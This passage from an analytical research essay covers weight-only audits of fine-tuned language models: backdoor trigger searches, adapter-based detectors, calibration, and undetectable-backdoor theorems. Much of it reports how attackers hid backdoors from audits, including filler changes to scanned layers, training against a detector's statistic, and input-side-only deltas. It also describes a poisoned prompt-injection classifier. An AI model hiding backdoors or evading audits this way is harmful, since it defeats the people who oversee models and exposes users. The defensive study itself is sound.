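Ahmed's experiments suggest where the wrong explanations come from. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without telling it what they classified. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of vehicles and animals, Claude correctly named the dataset and grouped outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the four vehicles in the usual order. When Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, Claude found the new group but gave those outputs the names from the usual order, labeling the airplane output "bird". It also named CIFAR-10 as the dataset for networks trained on photographs of fast food. It had found a real pattern in the weights and filled in the meaning from memory. Most of these results come from single runs, but they fit the Institute's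 finding that Astra called an unfamiliar game Frogger after describing its layout almost exactly.

### When a description counts as evidence

A fluent and confident description of a delta proves very little. When the Institute's researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%. An auditor therefore needs to know what the describing model would have written if the audited model's delta had been different.

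Shuffled or random weights are the easiest control to run, but they are also the easiest to pass because they don't resemble a real fine-tune. Another fine-tune's delta is a harder test, and the learned encoding of skill adapters failed it. For an audit, the best control would be a harmless fine-tune on the same subject. If a reader describes a suspect model as one that "criticises Elon Musk", the auditor should give the reader the delta of a model trained on neutral answers about Musk. A reader that recognises only the subject will describe that model as critical of Musk too.

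All 100 of Goel and colleagues' test models for hidden topics had a hidden topic, so the results don't show what their method would output for a model without one. The training data for *LoRAcles* may have a similar gap. Its public preview includes four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model learned about dog adoption, and all four have the answer yes. The full dataset may well include questions with the answer no. If it doesn't, a reader could learn to answer yes to any leading question, including "Were you trained to insert malicious code?"

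A description is also more convincing if nobody could have guessed it without the adapter. In the household game, the base model won 58% of games with instructions from an agent that had studied the right adapter, and 52% with instructions from one that had studied an adapter for a different task. A capable writer can work out good advice about household chores without the adapter. By contrast, when the task was to convert software commands into configuration files with arbitrary conventions, studying the right adapter led to exact matches in 21% of cases and studying the wrong one led to none. So "the model gives helpful medical advice" is weak evidence that the reader has understood a medical fine-tune, but the name of an obscure drug that the model recommends would be strong evidence.

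The most direct way to confirm a description is to run the suspect and the base model on the same prompts and see whether only the suspect does what the reader described. The weight reading then suggests what behaviour to test for, which would be useful enough for many auditors. An auditor who refuses to run the suspect could look for the described behaviour with a different weight-only method, such as checking whether a lens ranks the relevant words highly. Agreement between the two methods would rule out the possibility that the reader simply made the description up, but both could still be responding to the subject of harmless training data.

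Descriptions of backdoors are the hardest to confirm. If a reader reports a hidden tendency to talk about basketball and ordinary questions don't trigger it, the description may be false, or the questions may have lacked the trigger.

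## Labelled collections, reference fine-tunes and model size

A weight reading isn't evidence of harm until the auditor knows how often harmless fine-tunes produce the same reading. This is the third premise in the argument for weight-only audits. If "ledger" ranks first in the vocabulary, or a delta has a similarity of 0.02 with an "evil" vector, the auditor has to compare that result with those from other fine-tunes. How useful the comparison is depends largely on which fine-tunes the auditor chooses.

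### Setting a threshold

Suppose an auditor computes one number for each delta and has n clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The simplest rule is to flag a suspect whose number is higher than all n. If the suspect is just another clean fine-tune of the same kind, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest number, so the chance of a false alarm is

1 / (n + 1)

With four clean fine-tunes this is 20%. To get it down to 1%, the auditor needs 99. The formula holds whatever the number measures, but only if the suspect and the clean fine-tunes are of the same kind. If all the auditor's fine-tunes are small adapters for exam questions, and the suspect is a customer-service model that trained for ten times as long, its number may be higher for reasons unrelated to harm.

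An auditor with only clean fine-tunes can limit false alarms but can't estimate how many harmful models the rule would miss. That requires harmful examples, preferably similar to what attackers will really upload. With a labelled collection of both kinds, the auditor can estimate both error rates and learn which measurements to use. An auditor who has neither kind can only look for something odd within the suspect model itself.

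*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) takes this last approach with image classifiers. The final layer has one row of weights for each class, and a backdoor that sends triggered images to one class tends to raise the average weight in that row. The auditor can test whether any row is an outlier. This is hard to do with a language model, because a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests doesn't favour a single token, and adapters usually leave the final layer unchanged. The closest equivalent is probably the trigger search of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which compares each token only with the rest of the vocabulary. That search ranked "BadMagic" first in harmless control models too.

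*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tests two ways of removing what all fine-tunes share from a delta, on three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". Subtracting the delta of a real reference fine-tune was clearly safer than guessing at the shared part by deleting the strongest singular directions. With the whole delta, "protocol" ranked in the top five every time, and after subtracting the delta of one clean fine-tune it ranked 1st, 2nd and 1st. Deleting the two strongest directions of each matrix instead put it at 2,628th, 2nd and 1st, and deleting five put it at about 34,000th, 3,400th and 22nd.

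### A detector trained on 500 adapters

With a labelled collection, the auditor can let a classifier find the difference. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, extended their earlier detector, which had classified 97 of 100 test adapters correctly, to three base models with two to three billion weights. It works as follows:

1. Take the deltas of the four attention matrices in one layer. For each, compute the largest strength σ₁, the overall size, the share of the total strength in σ₁, the entropy of the strengths, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme entries dominate the matrix.
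2. Standardise each of the resulting 20 numbers by subtracting its average over the training adapters and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Multiply each number by a learned weight, add them up, and convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression.
4. Flag the adapter if its score exceeds a threshold. When the clean and poisoned scores in a validation set don't overlap, the threshold goes a quarter of the way up the gap between them.

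Entropy measures how evenly a delta spreads its strength over its directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total strength in direction i,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.95. Three equal strengths have an entropy of 1.10. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to lower the entropy, because a rule as simple as "print HACKED after cf" would concentrate the delta in few directions.

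For each base model, the researchers trained 400 clean adapters (50 on each of eight public datasets) and 100 poisoned ones. Half of the poisoned adapters responded to the trigger "cf" and half to "Important update:", with 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples poisoned. The detector made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters per base model.

This result is strong but narrow. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training adapters and four of their eight datasets, with different random seeds. All the adapters changed only one layer. Each detector had no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

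Each base model needed its own detector. The most useful single statistic was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and the share of σ₁ for Qwen. Across about 2,100 adapters, the average statistics differed much more between base models than between poisoned and clean adapters.

Other supervised detectors also need labels. PEFTGuard (Sun et al., 2025) applies a learned classifier directly to an adapter's weights, and Paul (2026) classifies an adapter's training objective from features of its weights. Khilar says these methods achieve perfect separation but need a labelled population for calibration. Identifying the training objective also does not show whether a model is harmful, since the same objective can produce both helpful and deceptive models.

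### Why labels are scarce

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. But Han and colleagues note that many shared adapters have incomplete metadata, few training details and no usable way to evaluate them. The researchers trained their own collections instead, and took the labels from the training data or from measured test scores.

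Confirmed harmful uploads are harder still to collect, because confirming a backdoor usually means finding its trigger. An auditor also can't assume the remaining uploads are clean. Some may have backdoors that nobody has found, and others may come from honest people who trained on flawed code and never noticed the emergent misalignment. If the auditor puts these in the clean set, the classifier will learn to label similar models as clean.

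Researchers therefore make their own labels. *LoRAcles* derives them from training documents, but those labels cover only the documents' subject matter. Labels for harm usually come from deliberately poisoned fine-tunes. A team that makes hundreds of these will naturally automate the process, using one rank, one set of training settings and a couple of triggers.

### Learning the recipe instead of the harm

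A classifier will use any difference between the harmful and harmless models, even one unrelated to harm. Suppose a team poisons a dataset by adding 5% more examples and always trains for three passes over the data. The poisoned models then get 5% more training steps, and perhaps slightly larger deltas. A detector that measures delta size could score perfectly on the team's test set, then flag every honest uploader's adapter that was trained for slightly longer. Testing on adapters trained with new random seeds wouldn't expose the problem, because the poisoned ones would still get 5% more steps.

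Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind their clean adapters, but describe the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate. If the poisoned adapters came from only one or two datasets, the detector could partly be recognising those datasets rather than the poisoning.

Another of their results makes me more suspicious. They decoded the strongest direction of a Llama attention matrix into words and recorded where a variant of "HACK" ranked in the top 20, using rank 21 if none appeared. The average rank was 4.75 for adapters with 5% poisoning, 9.59 with 3% and 20.35 with 1%. At 1%, the backdoor was almost invisible by this measure, yet the detector caught every poisoned adapter. It may have detected a subtler sign of the backdoor, or something else about how the team made the adapters.

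For comparison, Lelle's experiments use a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, trained to label prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack another model. The backdoor makes the model label any prompt that begins "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as benign. The table shows how well individual statistics separated clean from poisoned adapters in the two projects, measured by AUROC (guessing scores 0.5).

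| Statistic of the delta | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, three base models | Lelle, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | 0.57–0.61 | 0.98 |
| Concentration in the strongest directions | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Entropy of the strengths | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81 |

Size was nearly useless for detecting backdoors in the first project and nearly perfect in the second. Concentration was useful in the first but close to chance in the second. Only entropy gave consistent results across both. Lelle's adapters change seven kinds of matrix in all 28 layers, and the projects also differ in task and backdoor, so each result may hold for its own adapters. But neither size nor concentration can be a general sign of a backdoor.

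Lelle's best statistic also doesn't seem to measure the backdoor itself. It starts with the typical size of an entry in each of the 196 deltas,

s = ‖ΔW‖ / √(rows × columns)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes the standard deviation of the 196 values. In units of 0.0001, four clean adapters had values between 1.024 and 1.052, and 30 poisoned ones had values between 1.062 and 1.119. That is perfect separation, but the gap is only about a third as wide as the range of the four clean values. Lelle sets the threshold at the highest clean value, which by the formula above has a one in five chance of flagging a fifth clean adapter.

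Lelle trained a separate adapter with only ten poisoned examples, and it had a value of 1.113. Its trigger worked on 1.7% of prompts, the same as for a clean adapter. Adapters with 20 poisoned examples averaged 1.085, although their triggers worked about 70% of the time. So the statistic can be high with no working backdoor, perhaps because a few examples with contradictory labels are enough to change how the model trains. Adding the same number of prefixed examples with correct labels would be a good control, but Lelle's clean adapters had no added examples.

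A hosting service might still want to know about a failed attempt at poisoning. Lelle makes a similar argument about rank-8 adapters, where the statistic separated clean adapters from poisoned ones even though the backdoor worked only half the time. But detecting failed attempts is useful only if honest mistakes in a dataset don't affect the statistic in the same way.

### Calibrating on clean fine-tunes alone

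An auditor who can't get examples of harmful fine-tunes can still train clean ones. Khilar's trigger search needs only five clean fine-tunes for reference, and the development runs suggest that they don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. On six backdoored models, the search found a trigger token every time, whether the reference fine-tunes were trained on the same task or an unrelated one.

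Differences in the recipe caused problems, but rescaling the deltas fixed some of them. If a clean suspect was trained at a higher learning rate and its delta is twice the usual size, nearly every token will score higher than in the references. In the earlier example, that alone would put "ledger" four standard deviations above its average. Khilar rescaled each delta to the median size of the clean ones before comparing them. This reduced false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the method still detected every backdoor. Six models are too few to estimate an error rate, and rescaling can't help if the suspect differs in subject matter instead of size.

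*SilentCall* describes an audit with a much more demanding reference, a clean model trained with the suspect's own recipe. For each matrix, the audit compares the distribution of weights with that in the base model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference, over all possible values, between the fractions of weights below that value in the two models. If 50% of the base's weights are below zero and 50.3% of the suspect's are, the statistic is at least 0.003. The audit then takes the highest statistic across all the matrices.

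| Base model | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned model moved further than the clean one at both sizes, even when the researchers compared them after the same number of training steps. But the clean 8B model moved four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no single threshold would work for both sizes. The ratios also come from one clean recipe at each size, with poisoned examples making up about half of the poisoned model's training data. A smaller share might well produce a smaller ratio.

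A reference fine-tune is hard to get in practice. The researchers suggest that model hubs could train one, but a hub would need the suspect model's training data with the poison removed, and anyone who could remove the poison would already have found it. A hub could instead use similar data and the settings on the model card, but the card may be false, and the researchers haven't tested how much mismatch the audit can tolerate.

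### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights

Lelle repeated the backdoor experiment on the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, with four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones. The statistic that had perfectly separated clean from poisoned among the smaller adapters now had an AUROC of 0.645. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70, and the best detected only nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any clean ones.

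With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96% of the time on the larger model and 31% on the smaller. But on the larger model, the change it made to the statistic was too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between training runs. The table again uses units of 0.0001.

| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from poisoning | 0.046 | 0.0053 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.011 | 0.021 |

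Most of the remaining variation came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and the choice of examples to poison. Every 7B adapter trained with seed 1 had a value between 0.573 and 0.600, and every one trained with seed 42 had a value between 0.623 and 0.642. These ranges held regardless of the number of poisoned examples, so an auditor could learn more about the seed than about the poison from this value.

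The comparison slightly disadvantages the larger model, because six of its poisoned adapters had only three or five poisoned examples, and most of those backdoors rarely worked. Those weak backdoors don't explain the failure, though, because the three adapters with 15 poisoned examples averaged 0.613, the same as the clean ones.

It is less clear that size caused the failure. Lelle tested only one model with 7 billion weights, and the same statistic also failed on Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than the model where it worked. Four other statistics separated three clean Llama adapters from three poisoned ones. But a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate the two groups by chance, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. The experiments give stronger evidence that a statistic calibrated on one base model can fail on another.

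Older work on image models supports the same conclusion. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran public contests in detecting backdoors. In one contest, the average size of the weights detected poisoned image classifiers no better than chance, according to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which Khilar quotes, concludes that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Khilar also cites a possible reason from the 2024 paper, that spare capacity in a model may conceal poisoning well enough to defeat weight analysis altogether.

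However, weight readers exist for models with 30 and 70 billion weights, and one contest entrant found the trigger of a 671-billion-weight model starting from its deltas. So the deltas of large models do contain readable information. A weight reader may handle large models better than a method that uses one summary number, because it receives thousands of directions. A new random seed can change a delta's size, but it probably doesn't change what the fine-tune was about.

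I therefore take Lelle's result as evidence against simple statistics, not against reading large models in general. But the successes on large models consist of descriptions and triggers. They don't measure how often a harmless fine-tune of the same size would look harmful, and calibration at that size is still mostly untested.

### Rank, breadth and the number of models

Real audits involve higher-rank deltas than these experiments, as well as larger models. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed all the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32, although the statistic still separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones within each rank. Part of this may be an artefact of omitting the α/r scaling. Lelle describes computing the statistic from BA and kept α at 16, so the full delta would be 2BA at rank 8 and 0.5BA at rank 32.

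An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files and use a separate threshold for each rank. Full fine-tunes are a bigger gap, because the supervised detectors covered here were built for adapters. Khilar's models are full fine-tunes, but they are small.

The breadth of the fine-tune probably matters more. Lelle's clean adapters were all trained on the same 546 examples and differed only by seed, and the poisoned adapters differed from them by about 4% on the statistic. Adapters on a public repository differ in task, data and learning rate, and I expect these differences to change the statistic by far more than 4%. The clean adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues are more varied, but each was trained on only one dataset.

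A broad fine-tune may also hide a backdoor without weakening it. In 161 training runs, *SilentCall* found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. It never took hold with fewer than 750, and often did from about 1,000. An attacker could therefore keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and add ordinary data, which would also change the weights and make the backdoor's contribution harder to pick out. The runs used at most 3,181 clean examples, so the result may not hold for a fine-tune with a million.

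Screening many models takes little computing time, since Lelle's statistic takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. Calibration is more demanding. A service that supports 20 base models would have to train 10,000 labelled adapters to build a detector like that of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues for each model, or 30,000 if it also needs separate detectors for three ranks. Khilar's approach would require only 100 clean fine-tunes.

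False alarms also grow with the number of uploads. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that screens 100,000 harmless adapters would have to investigate 1,000 of them by other means, or 5,000 at a rate of 5%. A perfect score on 50 clean test adapters is not enough to tell those two rates apart.

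## Deltas disguised by an adversary

Most of the tests described so far used models whose makers did not try to hide a change in the weights. The fifth premise of the case for weight-only audits is that readings still work when an uploader does try to hide one. How far this holds depends on what the uploader knows.

Careless uploaders take no precautions against weight audits. They include honest people whose models have picked up emergent misalignment, and attackers whose backdoors stay inactive in ordinary use but who never consider that somebody might inspect the delta. Cautious uploaders expect some kind of weight audit and take general measures against it. Informed uploaders know the detector, and can test a model against it before uploading or train the model to pass. Security researchers usually plan for informed uploaders, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence shouldn't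 depend on attackers not knowing how it works.

### Hiding a trigger from the vocabulary search

Khilar attacked the trigger search in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* in all these ways. The search scores every token at ten places in the early layers and returns the highest-scoring word.

| Concealment | Trigger named |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 |
| Change kept out of some scanned layers | 12 of 14 |
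| The same, with the untouched layers disguised | 10 of 12 |
| Change kept out of all scanned layers | 4 of 8 |
| The same, with plausible filler in the untouched layers | 0 of 16 |
| Training against the search's own statistic | 0 of 2 |

The second and third rows are largely the same result, so together they are less reassuring than they look. In both, the search missed the same two models, which shared the trigger "Pelican dossier:". Khilar also chose which layers to scan after learning that this kind of concealment left a trace in the deepest of them, so the method was partly fitted to the attack.

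When fine-tuning had changed only layers beyond those scanned, the search could still move deeper if it found the early layers unchanged. Adding filler changes to the early layers removed that clue, and the search then failed every time. One kind of filler destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, which is why Khilar in one place describes this evasion as a coin flip for the attacker. Another kind destroyed it in none of eight, so an attacker who used that kind would keep the backdoor. That filler also looked less like a real fine-tune, so auditors might be able to test for it.

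Scanning more layers didn't solve the problem. In one of these models, the trigger ranked first when Khilar scanned three deeper layers alone, but not when those layers were part of a wider scan. Some places produce much higher scores than others even in clean models, and these scores outranked the useful ones. Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each score by the highest score from clean models at the same place. This cut the success rate on undisguised backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8, because the places with high clean scores were also where triggers showed up best.

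The last row of the table shows the most serious result. Training against the statistic stopped the search from identifying either trigger, at every strength Khilar tried. The backdoors still worked on 100% of triggered prompts, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%. The experiment was small, with two triggers and one training run per setting, but the attacker needed only the base model and the published formula.

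But in all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first at some single place in the weights, and only the combined ranking failed. In that ranking, a trigger token fell to between 2nd and 8th for "Quartz ledger:" and to between 161st and 863rd for "Pelican dossier:". Khilar considers reporting the top word from each place instead of one word overall. That might not be enough, since the place where "Quartz ledger:" ranked first was in a layer deeper than the search normally scans. Nobody has measured how many false leads such a list would contain for clean models, and an informed attacker could also train against the list.

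Detecting that a model has a backdoor seems to be easier than identifying its trigger. Khilar's detection test missed no backdoors among 50 suspect models, which included several kinds of concealment. However, Khilar does not list any models trained to evade the test's statistic.

### Letting the suspect decide where to look

The uploader controls the size of every change, so if an auditor reads the layers that the fine-tune changed most, the uploader can decide which layers those are.

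Khilar learned this by defeating a series of rules for choosing which layers to read. The first rule, to read the earliest layers that had changed at all, identified the trigger in 6 of 8 models whose early layers were untouched, but in 0 of 10 once those layers contained harmless changes. The next rule ignored any layer that had changed much less than in clean fine-tunes. It recovered 6 of 8 disguised triggers, but 0 of 8 when the harmless changes were as large as those in clean fine-tunes.

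That second rule could fail even without an attacker. A model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate had small changes everywhere, so the rule left the auditor no layers to read. Collecting more clean fine-tunes weakened the rule further, because Khilar set the cut-off at 0.8 times the smallest clean value. If the smallest value is 0.96, the cut-off is 0.77. Adding a clean model with a value of 0.6 lowers the cut-off to 0.48, which lets more disguised layers pass.

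A third rule compared each layer's change with the suspect's typical change. It passed the tests by only 4%, and Khilar expects that an attacker who spent longer hiding the changes would defeat it. The final method therefore reads a fixed set of layers and skips only those whose delta is exactly zero. The 0 of 16 result shows that even this exception gives an attacker some influence over which layers are searched.

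Other methods probably share this problem, since anyone who keeps only the four or twenty strongest directions of a matrix is also choosing what to examine by the size of the suspect model's weights.

### A change in matrices that the audit ignores

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a simpler form of evasion in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They trained a version of their whale backdoor that changed only the input-side matrices. The resulting model mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others, so the restriction did not weaken the backdoor. The output-side readings, which had previously ranked a whale word as high as first, ranked the highest whale word 261st, 2,327th or 3,007th, depending on the lens. Methods that run the suspect model still found the link to whales.

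The output-side delta of this model is exactly zero, so those three ranks can't reflect anything the model learned. They are a rough baseline for the shuffled whale model, where the best lens placed a whale word at rank 101. The same lens gave rank 261 for a zero delta, so rank 101 is weaker evidence of a surviving signal than it first appeared.

An auditor would notice that the output-side matrices hadn't changed, but couldn't treat this as suspicious, because Hu and colleagues' original LoRA adapters for GPT-3 also changed only input-side matrices (query and value). An uploader could therefore escape an output-side reading by accident. Reading both sides is the obvious remedy, but Petrowitsch and colleagues give no result for their input-side search on this model.

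### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

A better detector might catch everything that these methods missed. Cryptographers have asked whether some backdoors would defeat every detector, including ones nobody has invented yet. They define the problem as a game in which an auditor receives the full weights of a model, which is clean or backdoored with equal probability, and guesses which it is. If the auditor is right with probability p, the auditor's advantage is

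|2p − 1|

Guessing at random gives an auditor an advantage of 0, and being right 56% of the time gives 0.12. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no auditor with realistic computing power can get more than a vanishing advantage. It is statistically undetectable if the same is true even for auditors with unlimited computing power.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that backdoors in two simple kinds of classifier can be computationally undetectable, even to an auditor who has the training data as well as the weights. One kind uses random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. The first proof assumes that certain lattice problems are infeasible to solve, and the second assumes the same of a statistical problem called Sparse PCA. In both cases the attacker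 controls the random numbers used in training.

Sparse PCA is the problem of telling whether a set of random vectors is pure noise or varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. If 31 of 1,000 coordinates matter, there are more than 10⁵⁸ possible choices of those 31. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem when the extra variation is weak enough, but they haven't proved it.

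Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, use the same assumption for a more practical case, pretrained image classifiers with several layers. They also assume that the original classifier decides by a wide enough margin that a little noise in its weights doesn't change any answer. Under these conditions, no efficient auditor, even one who knows the general attack, keeps a fixed advantage as the layers get wider. In their experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12.

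The clean models in this theorem are copies of the original classifier with random noise added, unlike ordinary fine-tunes. An auditor with reference fine-tunes might well notice that the delta resembled noise and reject the model without knowing whether it had a backdoor. This auditor would also reject harmless models with added noise, but a hosting service might accept that if honest uploaders rarely add noise. The backdoored classifiers also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. If the noisy clean copies lose none, as the proof requires, an accuracy test could detect the larger losses at the sizes tested.

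The strongest guarantee comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They prove statistical undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses its input and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
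- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

If the first layer compresses n inputs to m outputs, the auditor's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this is roughly 0.1. The backdoor lets its owner change any input greatly while barely changing the output, and nobody else can feasibly find such pairs of inputs if standard lattice problems are hard. Such a backdoor is quite different from a phrase that makes a chatbot misbehave. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that, with the lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, someone without the secret can find even stronger ways to fool the model.

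The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues both assume an attacker who chooses the network's initial random weights. In a fine-tune, the initial weights come from the base model, which the auditor already has, so replacing them would produce a visible delta. These two results therefore bear mainly on whether the base model can be trusted, and less on audits of fine-tunes. The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues applies more directly to fine-tunes, because its attacker starts from a known classifier and changes it.

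None of the three covers a fine-tuned language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a result that other researchers have proved for language models. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that reading it reveals little more than running it. That method is far too slow for practical use, and even the clean models in the proof must contain scrambled programs.

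### Backdoors learned from poisoned examples

Most attackers don't construct weights by hand. They add poisoned examples to the training data and let ordinary training do the rest. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this limits how well they can hide a trigger:

1. A backdoor contains a rule that decides whether a prompt is a trigger.
2. If the attacker only poisons data, training learns this rule from labelled examples of prompts that do and don't satisfy it.
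3. When training succeeds, the model responds to triggers and ignores other prompts, so it has learned the rule.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't get into a model through poisoned labels, and a defender could reconstruct any rule that does get in. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

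The argument is sound, but it doesn't much help someone who has only the weights, because step 4 requires labelled examples of triggers. If the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", a single labelled example already contains it, and finding that example was the whole difficulty. Kaneko acknowledges that the weights don't provide such examples, and that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting a backdoor. Goel and colleagues' comparison of a trigger to an input hidden behind a hash function is therefore still fair for an auditor with no examples.

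Khilar seems too generous in describing the trigger search as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The search uses no labelled examples, so its successes are evidence of something Kaneko didn't prove. Its failures are also consistent with the theorem, because anyone could learn the trigger "Pelican dossier:" from labelled prompts, even though training against the statistic was enough to hide it from the search.

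Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, studied when a defence is possible at all. In Khilar's summary, the defender's best confidence is

max(½, 1 − c·d·ε)

where c is a constant, ε is how often the backdoored function differs from the clean one, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different functions the attacker could choose from. Suppose ε is one in a million and c is 1. If d is 100, the defender can be 99.99% confident. If d is a billion, the formula gives one half, which is no better than guessing. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so a large language model is much closer to the second case.

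The formula describes the worst case, in which the attacker may choose any function of the given kind. Kaneko points out that a poisoning attacker never has that freedom. For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests, a defender can succeed by inspecting the tree's structure without querying it. This is encouraging for weight-only audits, but a decision tree is far easier to read than a transformer.

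### Secret detectors and several detectors

Keeping the detector secret would help against some of these attacks, because an attacker must know a statistic, or a similar one, to train against it. But an attacker can restrict a change to input-side matrices without knowing anything about the detector, and a theorem about every efficient detector applies to secret ones too.

A test is also hard to keep secret if the hosting service announces its verdicts. The first detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues caught 96% of poisoned adapters in its test. If each retrained version had an independent 4% chance of passing such a detector, an attacker who submitted 50 versions would have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. The chance may be lower in practice because the versions would resemble each other, but the attacker would also learn something about the detector from each verdict.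 The service could limit attempts or delay its verdicts, but it would still face the objection that outsiders can't check a secret test's error rate and honest uploaders can't contest its results.

As a compromise, the auditor could publish the method but keep some details private, such as the reference fine-tunes. This would probably add little protection, since an attacker can train similar fine-tunes from the same base. The auditor could also choose the layers at random, but if a trigger stands out at one of ten layers and the auditor reads three, the audit has only a 30% chance of including the right one. Reading all ten takes little compute, so the auditor would be better off doing that and dealing with the extra noise.

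Using several different detectors looks more promising. An output-side reading, an input-side search and a trained weight reader examine different features of a delta, so one may detect a change that another misses. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single method in their comparison resisted every evasion they tried, and they recommend combining weight readings with methods that run the suspect model. But false positives accumulate, so five independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of clean models will together flag almost 5%. An informed attacker could also try to evade several detectors at once. Khilar did not test an attacker who combined the two kinds of concealment that worked, so it isn't known whether the combination would damage the backdoor.

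### Why a clean reading cannot clear a model

When some attackers are skilled, a positive result keeps much of its value, because their efforts to hide don't make honest models look worse, but a negative result loses most of its value. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads have a backdoor, and the detector catches 96% of those made by careless attackers. If every attacker is careless, four backdoored models pass, or about 0.04% of all the models that pass. If half the attackers know how to evade the detector, 52 pass, or about 0.5%, so the audit only roughly halves the original 1% risk.

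An auditor can't easily find out which of these situations applies. Tests on model organisms measure how well a detector catches undisguised changes, or the particular disguises that researchers thought of. A service can learn little about the uploads that evaded its detector from the uploads it rejects. The proportion of informed attackers may also rise once a popular service is known to use a particular detector, so a low miss rate in the first year may not last.

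Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it could have a backdoor. Like Choudhary and colleagues, they would put more effort into disabling backdoors without first finding them. Further training on clean data is the obvious method, but it is unreliable. It made Choudhary and colleagues' attack less successful in some classifiers but not others, and Khilar's backdoors still worked on 99% of triggered prompts after one pass over clean data.

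## Weight readings compared with activation and behavioural checks

An auditor who is willing to run the suspect model can examine its internal states as it processes text (an activation-based check) or its outputs (a behavioural check). Weight readings take a lot of decoding and calibration, so they are worth doing mainly when they reveal something these other checks miss.

### Dormant behaviour and supplied inputs

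Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it agree with the user after the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The backdoor is always present in the model's weights, but its activations and answers show it clearly only when the phrase is in the prompt. With the right prompt, activations and answers are much easier to interpret than a matrix of weights, because answers are in words and the auditor can read the text that produced each activation.

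*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger phrase. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal states into many separate features. When the trigger was known, these features distinguished prompts containing it from other prompts almost perfectly. An auditor usually has no prompts with the trigger, so this doesn't help much with an unknown backdoor.

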